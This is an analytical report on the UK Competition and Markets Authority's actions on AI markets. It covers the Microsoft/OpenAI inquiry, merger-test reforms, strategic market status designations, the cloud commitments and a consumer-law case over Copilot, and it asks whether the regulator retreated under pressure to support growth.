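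The events of November 2023 prompted the inquiry, but they were weaker evidence of control than they first appeared. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for reasons unconnected with Microsoft, and told Microsoft less than an hour before the public. Microsoft then announced that it had hired him, and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom had signed a petition threatening to leave. The CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver". It gave weight to the roles of Altman, the executives and the staff, and found that Microsoft's role in choosing the new board was not decisive. The threat to resign was surely more credible because Microsoft had jobs waiting, but helping to reverse one decision in a crisis falls well short of setting a company's policy year after year.

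The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not control, based particularly on recent changes to the compute agreement. It therefore found no new merger to review, but stressed that this "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". It had started the case because Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models in markets such as cloud services and office software, but it never had to decide whether that was likely. It also didn't reach the question of harm for Mistral or either of Anthropic's partners. It assessed the effect on competition of only one deal, which was for the team behind a chatbot that few people used.

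### Too timid, too broad or too slow?

Campaigners had wanted the CMA to act early. Article 19 (2024), a freedom of expression group, argued in a submission that May that authorities could have kept the search market open by stopping Google's acquisitions in time, and that unwinding a monopoly afterwards is slow and expensive. Five reviews without an intervention look like a retreat by that standard, but the CMA can block a deal only if the deal meets the conditions in the Act, however worrying it is. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows how hard those conditions can be to meet. In 2019 OpenAI had no UK sales, so an early review would almost certainly have failed the turnover and share of supply tests. By the time ChatGPT had made the partnership important, Microsoft had held its influence for too long for the CMA to review it.

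Businesses complained instead that the CMA's reach was too wide. Microsoft told the CMA that poaching staff is part of a free labour market and "self-evidently not the acquisition of an enterprise". Few employers hire almost an entire company, license its technology and pay its shareholders not to sue, so there is less reason to worry that any large round of recruitment would need a merger review, even if that objection had failed completely. According to Computer Weekly, the CMA replied that being clear about its jurisdiction over such arrangements allows it to make sure they do no harm. The decision still leaves some doubt for start-ups, because the CMA set no minimum size for a team and thought that know-how alone might be enough.

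The OpenAI case also took 15 months, almost all of them before the formal launch on 4 March 2025, and the decision came the next day. The law firm Macfarlanes noted in *Open and shut* that important parts of the partnership had changed during the inquiry, potentially in response to it. This would let companies loosen a contract until the CMA drops the case. The CMA linked the January 2025 changes to OpenAI's demand for compute, which Microsoft alone was struggling to meet. Whatever the motive, OpenAI became freer to choose its suppliers, a result a regulator might have asked for, but Microsoft gave the CMA no binding commitment to keep it that way.

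### Later deals and the reform of the tests

The CMA confined its decision to the partnership "in its current form", so it could look again if Microsoft's control increased. OpenAI was already planning to restructure, and has since done so, but the CMA did not know at the time what stake or rights Microsoft would end up with. As of June 2026, the case page for the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) listed no step after April 2025, although a new inquiry would probably have its own page. Microsoft already has material influence over OpenAI, so the legal question would again be whether it had moved to a higher level of control. OpenAI's large contracts with Oracle and others make that harder to argue than it was in 2023.

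The government wants to narrow the tests as part of its push for economic growth. On 20 January 2026 it opened a consultation on replacing the CMA's present discretion with fixed lists of factors for both material influence and share of supply, Osborne Clarke (2026) reported. The consultation closed on 31 March. The proposals would also allow the government to amend the tests later, according to Paul Weiss' *UK Government Consults on Sweeping Reforms to the Mergers and Markets Regimes* (2026).

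Both changes could affect AI deals. The CMA can currently measure a share of supply by any criterion it considers appropriate, whereas Willkie counted six permitted criteria in the proposal, including value, cost and price. The CMA used web visits to bring Inflection within its reach. Web visits don't measure value, cost or price, so the CMA would have to argue that they measure quantity, another criterion in the existing Act. For material influence, the effect depends largely on whether the final list lets the CMA consider a developer's dependence on its cloud supplier. If it doesn't, the reasoning the CMA developed for Mistral would have little use.

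Law firms that advise merging companies mostly like the direction of the proposals. Cleary Gottlieb told the government that the CMA had sometimes stretched its tests to reach deals with minimal connection to the UK, and that the proposals did not go far enough. The CMA responded that more sweeping changes were unnecessary and could create uncertainty. It had already revised its guidance on jurisdiction in October 2025, and Conventus Law thought the revision made the concepts somewhat clearer.

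The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026. HSF Kramer (2026) expected the bill to make it clearer to companies whether the CMA is likely to review a merger. The government had not published its formal response to the consultation when Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* appeared soon afterwards, so the final wording of both tests was not yet settled.

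## What did the CMA do with its other powers, and which promises did it keep?

Since January 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has let the CMA set rules for a very large technology firm because of the market position it already holds, even when there is no merger to review. In the update paper, the CMA named compute, search, mobile ecosystems and productivity software as areas it might consider. By December 2026 it had used the new powers in search and mobile and had proposed using them in business software. It had decided against using them for cloud computing, at least for the time being.

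### How strategic market status works

The CMA first investigates a firm's position in a particular digital activity, such as general search. It has nine months to decide whether to designate the firm, as Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business?* explains. To designate it, the CMA must find that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance, for instance because many other businesses depend on it. The firm's turnover must also exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. A designation lasts five years.

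Designation does little by itself. In its *Invitation to comment* (2026) on Microsoft, the CMA called it a gateway to later measures and stressed that an investigation does not assume any wrongdoing. After designating a firm, the CMA can impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules written for that firm, such as a ban on favouring its own products. A firm that breaks one risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA can also make "pro-competition interventions", which Macfarlanes' *Choice screens and data dreams* describes as a way to tackle the root causes of market power.

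The CMA can use conduct requirements to make some of its AI principles binding, mainly choice and fair dealing, but only for designated firms and mostly within the designated activity. A conduct requirement could stop Microsoft from favouring Copilot inside Office, but it would not normally determine how much Microsoft may invest in OpenAI or what rights Microsoft gets in return.

### Search and mobile

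The CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms later that month. The search designation covers AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries Google shows above its results) and AI Mode (a conversational form of search). The CMA left out Google's Gemini assistant but said it would keep that decision under review.

Google's designation covers AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. This boundary is awkward because a person can put the same question to either and get an answer from the same family of models. The CMA left Gemini out because designation requires entrenched power, and the leading chatbot was ChatGPT. If people move from search engines to assistants, the rules will cover a shrinking part of what Google does with AI.

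In January 2026 the CMA proposed conduct requirements for Google Search that directly affect AI. One would let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews while still appearing in ordinary search results. Few publishers can realistically leave Google Search, so Google could use their pages for its AI on terms that no rival developer could obtain. In the update paper, the CMA had worried mostly about firms withholding inputs from others, whereas this proposal addressed a firm whose position in an older market gave it an input cheaply. The CMA also proposed extending Google's duty to rank results fairly to its AI features.

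The mobile designations matter to AI because whoever controls a phone's operating system decides which assistant comes with it and how much access rival assistants get to the microphone or to other apps. The CMA began with a lighter method in mobile, and by the end of March 2026 it had consulted on commitments Apple and Google had offered, according to its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). It promised further measures in both search and mobile.

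### Compute: a finding of market power, but no designation

The CMA had been investigating the cloud market since October 2023. In the update paper, it said the inquiry would examine how foundation models might affect cloud competition, and that it would wait for the findings before considering compute for strategic market status.

The inquiry ended in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power, each with up to 40% of UK customers' spending on cloud services, while Google was a much smaller third. Customers found it hard to leave a provider or use two at once, partly because providers charged egress fees for moving data out of their clouds and partly because their systems did not work well together.

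Microsoft's software licences were a separate problem. Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its key business software than it charged customers of its own cloud, Azure, so businesses that relied on this software paid more to run it on a rival's cloud. In April 2024 the CMA had described how a firm might use its strength at one level of the value chain against rivals at another. Microsoft's pricing was a real case of this, although the input was established business software and the customers were mostly ordinary businesses.

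The inquiry identified egress fees, interoperability and Microsoft's licensing as areas for possible action. All three could matter to a business that keeps its data with Amazon and wants to use an AI service on another cloud. None addresses developers' access to scarce chips, the update paper's main concern about compute. Free data transfers also would not release Anthropic from its minimum payments to three cloud providers.

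The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board consider investigating both companies' cloud services for strategic market status. On 31 March 2026 the board announced that it would not do so for now. Amazon and Microsoft had instead offered a set of changes:

- no egress fees for a customer who is switching provider, for at least 180 days;
- lower fees for customers who use several clouds at once;
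- direct connections between their data centres and those of rivals;
- a clear process for customers and competitors to request better links between services.

The CMA thought AI might help here too, because coding agents can do some of the engineering work of moving an application to another cloud. But it said the effect of the changes on customers' choice "remains to be seen".

Six months later, the two companies had connected their data centres directly to other clouds, starting with Google's, and had dropped the fees for customers who leave, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage users' logins across clouds and to move whole systems. On 19 November it asked cloud developers for evidence on both, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It plans another progress update in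 spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation.

These changes are useful, and customers got them sooner than they would have through a nine-month investigation followed by consultations on conduct requirements. But the changes are voluntary, so the CMA cannot fine either company for abandoning them. It would first have to open the investigation it put aside.

### Microsoft's business software and Copilot

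The CMA made less progress on licensing, which was one of two reasons it opened a case on Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026. The other was that companies were building AI assistants and agents into familiar workplace tools, which the CMA said made this a "pivotal moment". Some of Microsoft's rivals had told the CMA that they faced limits on how well their products could connect to Microsoft's. The software had more than 15 million commercial users, according to the CMA's press release, and the CMA asked whether bundling and default settings were restricting their choices.

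On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. The proposal covers five digital activities and extends to Windows, Office, security tools, server software and databases, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). If the designation goes ahead, the CMA wants to look early at software licensing in the cloud and at whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. The consultation closed on 13 November, and the CMA must make its final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

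Microsoft disputes the CMA's view. Stanciuc reported that the company told Reuters all its products, including Copilot, are open and work with others. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, argues in *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) that AI is already loosening Microsoft's hold. It lists newer products that compete with parts of Office, including Lex for writing, Quadratic for spreadsheets, Gamma for slides and Fyxer for email.

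The list shows that companies can enter this market, but it doesn't show that a large employer could replace Office with these products. Such an employer will already have many of its files, logins and security settings in Microsoft's systems. A new tool may also need access to those systems to be useful, and some rivals complained about this access. Usage figures would be better evidence. If many businesses that pay for Office also pay for another company's assistant and can use it fully with their documents, the case for a rule on Copilot becomes much weaker.

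This is the CMA's most direct action on its 2024 warning, in which Copilot's place in Office and Windows was a main example, but it has been slow. A designation in February 2027 would come almost three years after the update paper, and the CMA would still have to consult before imposing any conduct requirement. Meanwhile, businesses are choosing their AI tools, and some may find it hard to switch once their staff have built their work around Copilot.

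### Consumer law

Under the Act, the CMA has also been able since April 2025 to decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law and to fine it. Previously it had to go to court. Emma Cochrane, the CMA's executive director for consumer protection, reported in *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) that it had opened 20 investigations by mid-October 2026 and, in the previous six months, had settled seven cases, imposed fines of over £11.8 million and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress.

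Little of this concerned AI. More than half of the fines came from three settlements over online pricing, with Gold's Gym, Wayfair and Buy It Direct. The CMA was also investigating five companies over misleading reviews, one of the abuses it had feared AI would make easier, but Cochrane did not link those cases to AI.

In the update paper, the CMA offered to consider issuing guidance if businesses were unsure how consumer law applied to AI. It has since published guidance on AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a business with little supervision. Existing law applies to these agents, and Cochrane stressed that businesses are still responsible for complying when they use new technology, which follows from the accountability principle.

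The CMA's clearest consumer case on AI is again about Microsoft and Copilot. From January 2025 Microsoft added Copilot to existing Microsoft 365 Personal and Family subscriptions. Customers paid nothing extra until renewal, when Microsoft moved them to a more expensive plan unless they chose another or cancelled, according to *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* by the law firm Slaughter and May. Microsoft also offered, for a limited time, a "Classic" plan with the old features at the old price. The new annual plans cost £25 more than the Classic ones, according to *Microsoft Copilot and subscription transparency* by the law firm Bristows.

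The CMA opened its investigation on 27 July 2026 to find out whether Microsoft had clearly told customers about these options before they renewed. It has made no finding and has promised an update by the end of the year, according to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026). Slaughter and May called the case one of the first to apply UK consumer law to the launch of an AI product.

Even a finding against Microsoft would address only part of the problem. Automatic upgrades can give an assistant to millions of people who never asked for it, which makes it harder for a rival to win them. Consumer law can require Microsoft to explain the cheaper plan and perhaps compensate people who missed it, but it cannot make Microsoft let a competing assistant work equally well inside Word, and the proposed designation is about business software.

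### The promised publications

The CMA ended the update paper with its plans for the rest of 2024. It promised a paper on AI accelerator chips and a further update on foundation models in the autumn. It also planned joint research with the other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators, on how consumers understand and use the models. It planned a joint statement with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, on how competition, consumer and data protection law interact in this field.

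None of the four appears on the review's case page, which in December 2025 still listed nothing after the technical report of 16 April 2024. The CMA had described the chips paper as part of the next phase of this review, and the autumn update was to be the direct successor to the April paper, so both belonged on that page. The other regulators could have published the two joint projects, so their absence is much weaker evidence that the CMA dropped them.

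The CMA has also replaced the fixed date with a statement that it "may publish further AI updates externally from time to time", and says it is building its AI work into all its activities. This is a reasonable way to organise a regulator, and the Microsoft case shows that the work is continuing. But the public no longer gets a regular account of the whole value chain. The chips paper is probably the greatest loss, because Nvidia is one of the six firms the CMA named in 2024, and neither the cloud inquiry nor the designations examined its position.

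### Retreat, or a change of method?

On 23 July 2024 the CMA issued a joint statement on AI competition with the European Commission, the US Department of Justice and the US Federal Trade Commission. The four authorities warned of much the same three risks that the CMA had described in its update paper, and endorsed fair dealing, interoperability and choice. The statement gave them no new powers and did not commit any of them to a particular case.

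The government then pressed regulators to support growth. In October 2024 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told investors that he would make competition regulators take growth seriously. In January 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. In a formal "strategic steer", it also asked the CMA to use its digital powers flexibly and proportionately to support growth, and to help deliver the government's plan for AI.

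The CMA's record since then can be read as a political retreat. It closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI six weeks after the change of chair, and a year later it put aside the cloud cases that its own inquiry group had recommended it consider. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, Macfarlanes called the decision a surprise and expected people to ask whether the CMA was under-using its new powers. The CMA listed the government's steer among the factors behind the decision.

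The CMA says it chooses the best tool for each problem, aiming for "the greatest possible impact for the UK as quickly and proportionately as possible" (March 2026 press release). Sometimes it imposes a binding rule and sometimes it reaches an agreement with the firm. It says it can always return to formal action if an agreement fails.

Some of the dates don't fit the theory that the CMA retreated. The CMA made four of its five AI merger decisions before Bokkerink left, and all three of its designations after Gurr arrived. It had also said in April 2024 that it would consider using its new powers on search, mobile and productivity software, so its later cases in those areas follow a plan that predates the growth agenda. Gurr took no part in the March 2026 decision on cloud and Microsoft. Justin Basini, the senior independent director, chaired the discussion in his place.

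The idea of a considered shift from merger cases to conduct rules fits cloud least well, because the CMA has not imposed any conduct rules there. Although it had found significant market power and had a recommendation to consider a case, it settled for promises it cannot enforce. Speed and the difficulty of running several large investigations at once are fair reasons for that. The steer probably made the lighter option more attractive too, though the published reasons don't show how much weight the board gave it. The designations also leave the partnerships largely untouched, since none governs the terms on which a cloud provider invests in a developer and sells it compute.
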